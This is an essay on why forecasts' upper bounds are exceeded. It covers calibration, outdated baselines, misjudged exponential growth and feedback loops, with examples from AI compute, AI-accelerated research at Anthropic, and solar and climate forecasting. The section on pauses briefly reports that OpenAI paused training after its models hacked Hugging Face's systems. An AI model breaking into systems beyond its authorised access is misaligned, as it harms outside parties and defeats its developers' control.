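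Feedback helps people give better-calibrated ranges. After Alpert and Raiffa showed two groups their results and told them to spread out their extreme values, the share of true values outside their 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%. In another group, it fell from 21% to 9%. Weather forecasters, who learn the outcome within a day or so, gave 75% ranges that missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in another, close to the correct 25%. Someone making AI forecasts for 2030 has to wait years for even one result.

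There is some evidence of the same error in AI forecasts. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini invited readers of his website to give 90% ranges for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of participants in a major programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could have answered 0 to 100%, but Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

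This shows overconfidence before anyone knows the answer, and Carlini found the same on every question. But his respondents were readers who chose to take part, and the AI Digest respondents were much better calibrated.

If the students' errors were symmetrical, 23% of the true values would lie above their 98% ranges and 23% below. Forecasts in the XPT also missed in both directions, with the same forecasters too low on AI and too high on green technology.

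### Old starting data

A forecaster who knows the growth rate exactly can still set the upper bound too low by treating an old figure as current. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and the data are t years old, every percentile is too low by a factor of gᵗ. Two-year-old data cause an error of about 3% for world carbon dioxide emissions, which grew by 1.7% a year, but a ninefold error for training compute that triples every year.

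An outdated starting figure can make an upper bound too low even when the forecaster predicts growth correctly. Suppose a forecaster believes that the largest training run uses 100 units of compute, but that figure is two years old and the current one is 900. They correctly expect compute to triple over the next year, so their median is 300, and they set a generous upper bound of four times the median, or 1,200. The outcome is 2,700, which a reader might wrongly attribute to unexpectedly fast growth.

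This is how some XPT participants came to forecast hardware prices higher than buyers were already paying. Few of them could have expected chips to become more expensive, since the arguments Hadshar lists from the teams' discussions include a historical tenfold improvement every decade.

When a price is falling, old data make the forecast too high, which still underestimates progress. Old data therefore lead forecasters to underestimate progress in any field that keeps moving in one direction. The error also affected surveys in which the organisers supplied the baseline, as with the August 2024 revenue figure and the out-of-date Cybench record in the AI Digest survey. This is the easiest error of judgement to correct, because a forecaster only has to check the date of the baseline and update the figure.

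### Underestimated growth

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series in which each value was e (about 2.7) times the one before, and asked them to estimate the tenth value. The correct answer was e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Nine in ten participants gave less than half of that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people's forecasts fitted a simple model. When a series grows by a factor of eᵇ at each step, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With b = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.2, their forecast grows by a factor of 1.22 per step instead of 2.72. Over five steps, the real series grows 148-fold and the forecast grows 2.7-fold.

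As that paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series didn't help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that turning the series upside down, so that it fell instead of rising, helped considerably. In a more recent experiment, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed at the graph or gave a number.

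These experiments tested intuition, but a serious forecaster can use a spreadsheet. Plotting the logarithm of a quantity turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend well. Forecasters answering the XPT hardware question also had to predict a falling price instead of a rising amount of computation, which should have weakened the bias.

The XPT forecasters' written reasons suggest instead a deliberate judgement that progress would slow. One question asked how much less computation developers would need to train an image classifier to a given standard. The superforecasters' medians implied that the requirement would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, while an Epoch estimate from historical data had it halving every 0.75 years. Over six years, the requirement falls 13-fold at the first rate and 256-fold at the second. Hadshar reports that forecasters who simply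 extended current growth gave answers above the median, while those at or below it assumed a slowdown, arguing in part that very high growth rates are hard to sustain.

A forecaster who is sure that an exponential trend is about to slow can set both the median and the upper bound too low, as happened with training compute in 2022. Most exponential trends level off, which may be why participants in laboratory studies underestimate growth.

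The carbon capture forecasts are evidence against a general failure to imagine fast growth from a small base, because they were far too high. The XPT superforecasters' median for 2024 was about 30 times the outcome, and the domain experts' was 60 times, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Compound growth can also lead forecasters to set the upper bound too low even when their median is right. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows by a constant factor of between 2 and 3 each year, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. After five years it lies between 32 and 243, with a median of 88. The top of the range is 155 above the median, but the bottom is only 56 below it. If a forecaster also puts the upper bound 56 above the median, at 144, about a quarter of outcomes will exceed it and none will fall below the lower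 bound. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by setting bounds as multiples of the median ("a third as much to three times as much") instead of adding and subtracting the same amount.

### Caution in consensus reports

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) suggested in *Climate change prediction* that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They may also fear that opponents will accuse them of exaggerating. This caution would keep the highest figures down in a report that many scientists have to agree on.

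Their strongest examples are sea level and Arctic sea ice. In 2001 the IPCC's central projection was that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice is a better test of an upper bound, because by 2007 the summer ice had retreated further than in any of the climate models behind that year's IPCC report.

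Brysse and colleagues also point out that none of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. When every model leaves out the same process, the top of the range is too low no matter how many models there are. But modellers may have left it out because they didn't know how to calculate it, rather than out of restraint.

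Other examples support the idea less well. Temperatures rose within the upper part of the projected range, and the IPCC's first report had projected more warming than occurred. Brysse and colleagues cite the claim that carbon dioxide emissions had reached the "worst-case scenario", but emissions were inside the full SRES range and later fell back towards the middle. Their evidence also comes partly from reviews that used overlapping data. They acknowledge that they looked at a small share of all climate projections and that each case probably has several causes.

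Brysse and colleagues used Roger Pielke's comparison of earlier IPCC reports with outcomes, but Pielke has more recently promoted a study that points the other way. According to the conservative outlet PJ Media's *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026), Galiani and colleagues used three AI systems to score how findings change between the IPCC's technical chapters, its summaries for policymakers and the news, and found that the summaries and the news consistently amplified them. This doesn't refute the earlier claim, because they compared the texts with each other, not with what happened. A chapter can be too cautious about sea level even if its summary is more dramatic.

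The case is even weaker for AI, because the XPT and LEAP collect numbers from individuals, who don't have to agree on a text or defend it in public. The closest parallel is the fall in the XPT experts' high forecasts for training costs during the discussions, but ordinary persuasion could explain that. Taking the median of the panel's upper estimates also discards most of the disagreement, which can lower a published bound even if no one on the panel is cautious.

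### Remembered failures

Upper bounds may look worse than they are because people remember the ones that failed. If 100 panels each publish a well-calibrated 95th percentile, about five outcomes will exceed their bounds. If people then write about all five failures but only one in ten of the 95 successes, a reader will find about 15 cases, and about a third of them will be failures.

The way to test for selection after the event is to look only at sets of questions fixed before the outcomes were known. In Steinhardt's contest, two of four benchmark scores exceeded the 95th percentile after one year. In the XPT, one of the four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights was beyond the superforecasters' equivalent bound, and none was beyond the experts'. Well-calibrated bounds would fail about once in 20 questions, so selection can't account for the whole pattern, though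 it may account for some of it. The 38 XPT questions with known outcomes included other indicators of AI progress, and surprising results are the most likely to appear in a summary.

A different way of collecting cases can make forecasters look too bullish. *2025 in AI predictions* checks public predictions about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025 and finds that most overestimated progress. Its author notes that people who make bold short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. A list of famous underestimates is biased the other way, and neither list can show how often upper bounds fail.

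### Ranges built from past errors

Forecasters who can't judge how wrong they are likely to be can measure their past errors instead. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, using the US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook, which gives a central "reference case" and several alternative scenarios without probabilities. For 18 quantities, such as the oil price and electricity sales, they used the errors of the outlooks up to 2002 to build ranges around the reference cases of 2003–2014.

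The range spanned by the official scenarios contained only 14% of the outcomes on average. Ranges built from past errors did significantly better on a score that penalises a forecast both for missing the outcome and for being needlessly wide. The most successful method, also one of the simplest, put a bell curve around the reference case and used past errors to set its width. It ranked first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities.

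Here is how it could work for a panel that has made ten similar forecasts before. Dividing each outcome by the panel's median forecast gives these ratios:

0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.2, 3.0

The panel's new median forecast is 100. The past ratios give an upper bound in several ways:

| Method | Upper bound | Stated chance of a higher outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the largest past ratio | 300 | 9% |
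| Bell curve on the logarithms, centred on the forecast | 213 | 5% |
| Bell curve on the logarithms, centred on the average past error | 269 | 5% |

If the new ratio comes from the same source as the other ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being the largest. This holds whatever the shape of the errors. By this method, a panel would need 19 past forecasts to support a 95th percentile.

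The second bound, 213, looks risky, because two of the ten past outcomes were higher relative to their forecasts than 213 is relative to the current one. Using it means assuming that the panel no longer forecasts too low, whereas using the third means assuming that the panel's forecasts are still as low as before. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting for past bias made the central energy forecasts worse for most quantities, except coal production and household energy use. Raising every AI bound because recent ones were too low could likewise make the bounds worse. If one unexpected acceleration caused those errors, the next surprise could be a slowdown.

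All three methods fail if the future differs too much from the past. This can matter even for deaths, which change slowly. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts* reports that, across 23 countries, two kinds of 95% range built from past errors contained 91% and 86% of yearly outcomes, so outcomes fell outside about two or three times as often as they should have. AI has a much shorter record, and ten ratios from the same two years may amount to only one or two independent surprises.

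### Comparison with simple rules

A forecaster can also check a bound against a simple rule that needs no judgement. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The combined median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, which suits simple rules.

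The no-change rule was also more accurate than the Annual Energy Outlook for 10 of the 18 quantities, partly because some trends, including American electricity sales, had recently flattened. For the 2022 MATH score, though, the rule would have been even further off than the forecasters, whose estimate was much too low.

A forecast that extends a trend depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. In January 2022 the largest known training run had used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If compute had doubled every six months from then on, as Epoch estimated, it would have reached 1.5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, about a third of Grok 4's estimated compute. The older trend of doubling every 3.4 months would have led to 6 × 10²⁷, more than ten times too much. Neither trend gave a reliable forecast, but the slower one was a useful check on upper bounds. Anyone whose 95th percentile was below 1.5 × 10²⁶ was giving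 the six-month trend less than a 5% chance of continuing, and should have had a strong reason.

### The cost of a wide range

Forecasters can always keep outcomes from exceeding their upper bounds by widening their ranges. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* proposes starting with an instinctive range, stretching it by half on a logarithmic scale to get a 50% range, then tripling that to get a 95% range. In its worked example, the instinctive range for the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, and the 50% range was 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already within the instinctive range.

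The post gives only a 50% range. Tripling it gives a 95% range of about 1,200 to 1.7 million yards. At 300 yards a game and 16 games a season, Brady would have needed to play for about 350 seasons to reach the upper bound. The range is almost certain to contain the true figure, but it is useless to anyone with a basic knowledge of football.

The best upper bound depends on the costs of setting it too low and too high. Suppose a power company is deciding how much capacity to build for data centres, and each unused unit costs it $1. If each missing unit costs $19, the company should build up to the 95th percentile of demand, where the expected saving from the last unit (5% of $19) equals the expected waste (95% of $1). If each missing unit costs only $3, it should stop at the 75th percentile. If it built enough to meet any possible demand, it would pay for capacity that it would almost certainly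 never use.

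## Which feedbacks push growth above or below a bound?

METR's time horizons have doubled about every seven months over the long run, but recent estimates are closer to every four months. Over two years, the slower rate produces about 11-fold growth and the faster rate 64-fold. A forecaster who correctly extends the slower trend from up-to-date figures and sets an upper bound at four times the median would allow for 43-fold growth. The outcome would exceed that bound if growth switched to the faster rate on the day of the forecast, but would stay within it, at 26-fold, if the switch came a year later.

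Forecasters can err by using old data or giving too narrow a range, but a forecast can also miss because the growth rate changes afterward. This often happens because growth has effects that speed it up or slow it down. If such a feedback was already at work when the data were collected, it is part of the trend, so anyone who extends the trend includes it without knowing. It pushes the outcome away from the forecast only if it gets stronger or weaker.

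A simple equation covers many of these loops:

dx/dt = k × xᵖ

x is the quantity, t is time and k is a constant. If p is 1, growth is exponential. As x rises, growth speeds up if p is above 1 and slows down if p is below 1. All three cases in the table start with a doubling time of seven months.

| p | Growth after two years | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8-fold | 106-fold |
| 1 | 11-fold | 380-fold |
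| 1.1 | 15-fold | 8,200-fold |

After two years the results are within a factor of two of each other, and noisy data might not separate them. After five years the highest is 78 times the lowest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that AI research could become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, for example because researchers are more productive.

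### Cost, investment and targets

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aeroplane falls as a factory builds more of them. Wright's law, as people now call it, is

C(x) = C₁ × x⁻ᵇ

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number built so far and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%, b is 0.32. A product whose first unit costs $1,000 then costs $107 after ten doublings, or 1,024 units.

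The law links cost to production, so how soon a product becomes cheap depends on how quickly people buy it. The cost falls to $328 in ten years if cumulative production doubles every two years, and to $107 if it doubles every year. A forecaster who extrapolates the past yearly fall in cost can therefore be badly wrong when sales accelerate, as happened with solar panels.

Lower prices attract buyers, whose orders lower the price further. If a 1% price cut raises yearly sales by e%, production follows the equation above with p = b × e. At b = 0.32, p exceeds 1 only if a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 3.1%. Few products are that sensitive to price, so this loop usually needs outside help to accelerate growth, such as a subsidy or a new use for the product.

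Investment can provide that help. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a cycle in which money pays for better infrastructure, which produces more capable AI, which attracts users and more money. The performance of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over six years, those rates compound to about 390-fold and 47-fold. The gap fits a commercial loop, but companies also started from a smaller base, since governments owned the largest systems in 2019. Only about half of the overall growth came from buying more chips, and the rest came from better chips.

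Investors respond to expected results as well as actual ones, so a widely believed forecast of fast progress can help attract the money that pays for that progress. If investors lose confidence, the same feedback makes a decline steeper.

The semiconductor industry went further and used a forecast as a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps listing what each new generation of chips would require, and by when, for the trend to continue. A lithography machine maker has to begin work years before a customer needs the machine, and it will take that risk more readily if it expects the suppliers of masks, materials and design software to be ready at the same time.

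A roadmap of this kind pulls outcomes towards the forecast. Companies that fall behind spend more to catch up, and a company that gets ahead gains less because its suppliers aren't ready. Moore's law was therefore accurate partly because people worked to make it so. AI has no shared roadmap, so an AI forecast that based its range on the small errors of Moore's law would probably set the upper bound too low.

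### AI that speeds up AI research

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and means that Claude can do most of the job after a broad instruction, with a person overseeing it. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where people and AI at least collaborate, but none had reached level 5, where the AI works without human involvement. Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records.

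The share of work that AI leads is not a measure of how much faster the research goes. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, even if the 26% took no time, research would be only 1.35 times faster, assuming that the shares correspond to working time. Doubling the speed requires halving the total time, so much of the saving would have to come from work that people still direct closely. At Anthropic, human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

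Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration, which the company meets when progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). METR partly disagreed, calling it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

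Anthropic's position then changed within weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

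METR based its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled mainly on benchmark scores. Since October 2025, these scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

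Employees reported a much larger effect, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress. In May, METR (2026) had already listed the sample size and the framing of the questions among the problems with an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

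| Figure | Who produced it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of research | Anthropic | Its own work records |
| Staff are 12 times as productive | Anthropic's staff | Informal polls |
| Progress is 1.9 times as fast | METR | Benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied |
| AI caused about 80% of the speed-up | METR | METR's judgement, with most of the best evidence redacted |

The first two figures are self-reported. METR did its own analysis for the others and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it relied on Anthropic's data.

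METR's plausible range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, leads to very different amounts of growth, because doubling a growth rate squares the growth factor over a given period. A quantity that had been doubling every seven months would grow 22-fold over two years at the low end of the range and about 1,250-fold at the high end.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Higher efficiency affects the pace of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI can help more with the search.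 Progress sustains its own acceleration if

s + r × m > 1

where s is the percentage change in the pace of improvement from the direct effect of a 1% rise in efficiency, m is the percentage rise in AI capability, and r is the percentage change in pace for each 1% rise in capability. The left-hand side is the exponent p from the equation at the start. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, there is no loop through AI, and s alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find.

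Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the strength of this loop. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though this estimate also relies partly on self-reported gains among AI engineers. They add that the figure appears to be rising.

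A loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still have a large effect. At 9% instead of 15%, it has about 60% of the required strength. By their equations, an improvement from outside the loop then leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. If the strength stays constant, these add up to 2.5 times the original improvement. At half the required strength, the total would be twice the original, and at 90% it would be ten times. METR's twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself. The closer the loop gets to the required strength, the more a small measurement error affects an upper bound.

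In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They also discussed why an acceleration might fade. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, overall efficiency only doubles. A short burst of growth like this could push an outcome past a two-year bound but have little effect on growth afterwards.

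AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. In that case, benchmark scores could exceed their upper bounds while revenue and economic growth stayed below theirs.

Progress may also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method like this can raise the growth rate for a while without making the next advance easier. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thought a breakthrough might have started Anthropic's speed-up but couldn't explain why the speed-up had lasted so long.

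### Shortages

Growth also creates obstacles to further growth. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, while the computation they performed per watt rose by 34% a year. If the power available at a site stopped growing, performance could rise only as fast as efficiency, doubling about every 28 months instead of every nine. Over five years, performance would grow about fourfold instead of nearly a hundredfold.

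*Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that power will become the main limit. On current trends, the largest system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. The two million chips it would need seem easier to obtain, since they would be between 1% and 27% of that year's estimated production. But companies can spread a training run over several sites, so a power shortage is more likely to limit the size of the largest supercomputer than that of the largest training run.

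Memory chips have also been in short supply in 2026. If AI companies spend twice as much on memory and its price rises by 60%, they get only 25% more memory. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, but these take years to open, so a shortage can slow growth for several years and then become a glut.

A slowdown in compute growth would delay AI more if research can't advance without additional compute. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and growth over two years falls from 11-fold to 3.3-fold. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success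 rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the estimated delay was seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models. Within each family, only the training compute differed. Time horizons rose with compute at a fairly steady rate, as the model requires, but two families are limited evidence. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which excludes the feedback loop in which AI does the research. METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against a strict link between compute and progress. The model's dates are therefore better read as showing the delay to expect if AI-assisted research turns out to matter little.

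METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Pauses

Companies can also slow down by choice. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had put new frontier releases on hold.

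Pauses of this length have a small effect compared with a change in the growth rate. If a quantity doubles every four months, a six-week halt leaves it about 21% lower at every later date. A halt would have to last more than ten months to cut two-year growth from 64-fold to 11-fold. The loss from a six-week halt may be smaller than 21%, because researchers can keep working on other things during a pause. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, out by November.

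Many forecasts also concern the best result or the largest training run from any company. When one developer pauses, that record can keep rising at the pace of its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because they are so close, a pause by one of them makes little difference to the record across all companies.

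A waiting period could do more, because it would slow every round of the loop. Anthropic now keeps a newly trained frontier model away from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If each generation doubled AI's capability, took four months to build and couldn't begin without the previous model's help, a 90-day wait would stretch the doubling time from four months to about seven. In practice, researchers would continue with older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

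### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can lead people to prevent what it describes. Suppose modellers warn that yearly carbon dioxide emissions will reach 20 billion tonnes of carbon unless governments act. Governments then tax carbon and subsidise solar power, and emissions reach only 14 billion tonnes. The policies may have prevented all 6 billion tonnes of the difference, they may have had no effect because the warning was 6 billion tonnes too high, or the truth may be somewhere in between. The final figure is consistent with any of these, and nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had ignored the warning.

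Real emissions present the same difficulty. Their growth has slowed since 2013, but climate policy is only one of several possible causes. The causes also overlap. When one country subsidises solar panels, cumulative production rises, and by Wright's law panels become cheaper everywhere. Emissions may then fall in countries with no climate policy. Comparing countries with and without subsidies would therefore underestimate the subsidies' effect.

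This can make a record of warnings look worse than it was. Suppose experts give 20 disasters a 50% chance each, and ten of them would happen if nobody acted. Governments act on the more convincing warnings and prevent eight of the ten. Only two disasters happen, so the experts appear to have exaggerated fivefold, although their probabilities were right for a world without action. A record can also look better than it was, because a forecaster whose warnings were baseless can always claim that the response prevented the disasters.

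Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating in advance what they expect with and without a policy. The SRES scenarios cover only the case without new climate policy, so their high figures are hard to test once governments adopt such policies. Researchers can still check the parts that policy hardly affects, such as population. They can also rerun the old model with the policies that governments adopted, though the result then depends on the model's estimate of their effects.

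AI forecasts now face the same difficulty. Anthropic announced that it expected AI progress to become twice as fast, then delayed its next model and asked Congress to limit the pace of AI development. If progress in 2027 is slower than Anthropic forecast, the forecast may have been wrong, or the delay and any new law may have slowed progress. Publishing a forecast of progress without a delay beforehand would help separate these explanations only if the company also said how much it expected the delay to slow progress.

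## How far can the record in other fields be applied to AI?

Forecasters expected the fast growth of solar power to level off, and it didn't. Some forecasters later made much the same mistake about AI training compute. But energy forecasters also overestimated growth in nuclear power, hydrogen and carbon capture. The energy record is therefore a poor reason to raise every AI bound by a standard factor, but it is more useful for identifying which AI quantities forecasters are likely to underestimate.

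### Solar power and the IEA's scenarios

The IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* describes several possible paths for energy. The 2010 edition projected 180 GW of installed solar by 2024. The world reached that level in January 2015, according to a report by the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the IEA, cited in pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that yearly additions decline to 90 GW by 2035 in the main scenario of the 2018 edition. In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University put additions in 2024 at 593 GW, more than six times that figure.

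The 2018 figure comes from a central scenario, so exceeding it did not break an upper bound. But the IEA also published a scenario with much stronger climate policies. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* found that yearly additions in that scenario were about twice those in the main scenario by 2040. If the main scenario stayed near 100 GW, the high one reached roughly 200 GW, and the world added about three times that in 2024. Some counts use the panels' rated output and others use the smaller amount that reaches the grid. That difference might explain a gap of a quarter but not a factor of three, so actual additions did exceed the IEA's range of scenarios.

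In the most ambitious scenario of the 2022 edition, annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. Actual additions have not exceeded that peak so far, but the 2024 figure was only slightly lower.

According to Koomey, the IEA's main scenario went wrong because each year the agency raised the starting point to match actual sales, then projected roughly flat additions from there. The IEA seems to have reasoned that policy drives sales, so unchanged policies mean unchanged sales. Yet the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25% with every doubling of cumulative production. If the world starts with 500 GW and adds 100 GW a year for two decades, the total grows fivefold and costs fall by 40 to 49%. A price drop that large would probably increase sales even if policies stayed the same. Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar and wind power a grid could take.

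The IEA told DW that its critics' claims rest on "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook", and its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* says that none of the scenarios in the 2025 edition "is a forecast". A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that this defence excuses any error.

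The IEA's defence is reasonable for the main scenario, which showed what would happen under a given set of policies that governments then changed. The defence is weaker for the high scenario, which already assumed a large change. It also doesn't cover the IEA's separate reports on renewables, which do contain forecasts. In November 2020 one of these included an "accelerated case" for wind and solar. Six months later the IEA's new forecast was higher than that case, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021), though this doesn't show that actual growth was higher too.

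Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, answered differently in 2015, saying that 95% of its renewable projections, those for hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot" and that solar supplied only 0.1% of the world's energy (pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*). The claim about wind is doubtful, since the Energy Watch Group found that wind capacity in 2010 was 260% above the IEA's 2002 projection and 104% above its 2004 projection. Solar's share was indeed that small, but errors in forecasting it would soon matter more, because solar output had been growing by about 44% a year. At that rate, 0.1% becomes 1% in just over six years.

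Commercial forecasters did little better. In 2022 the consultancy DNV expected the world to add 300 to 500 GW of solar a year from 2030, according to its *Energy Transition Outlook*, but additions exceeded 500 GW two years later. The evidence on a second forecaster, the research firm BloombergNEF, is mixed. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021 in 2019 and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW. However, DNV counts 150 GW for 2021, which is inside the original range and below the revised one.

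DNV's figures also show that solar growth slowed for a while. Yearly additions grew 47% a year from 1 GW in 2004 to 10 GW in 2010, then 29% a year to 100 GW in 2019. Growth then picked up to about 43% a year, bringing additions to 593 GW in 2024. A forecast made in 2010 that growth would slow would have been right for nine years. Extending the 47% trend from 2010 would have given over 2,100 GW for 2024, 3.6 times the actual figure, while assuming that additions would stay at 10 GW a year would have been too low by a factor of 59.

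Annual solar installations may now be reaching a plateau. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), in October 2025 the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of new solar capacity that year, slightly less in 2026–2028 and close to 700 GW in 2030. It also cut its forecast for all renewables by 5%. Repeated forecasts of a plateau will eventually be right, but that won't make the earlier ones more accurate.

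### What energy technologies cost

For costs, the upper bound on progress is the lowest cost that forecasters thought plausible. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year. After ten years, a 6% annual decline leaves 54% of the original cost and a 15% annual decline leaves 20%, so even the most optimistic projection gave a final cost more than two and a half times too high.

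Nine modelling teams produced all 2,905 projections, for one technology over one decade, and the teams shared many methods, so the projections should not be counted as 2,905 separate failures. Many models of this kind also include a "floor cost", a price that the modellers assume a technology can never go below. It limits how far prices can fall, much as a resource ceiling limits growth, and solar costs fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues explain that modellers need some such limit, because otherwise falling prices and rising sales reinforce each other until the model projects panels being built faster than anyone could build them. But nobody knew where the limit should be, and every limit pushed the projection towards slower progress.

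The same models did better with coal, oil and gas, whose prices have shown no long-run trend for 140 years. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies, like these fuels, don't get steadily cheaper. A researcher who studies solar panels and batteries has therefore picked unusual cases.

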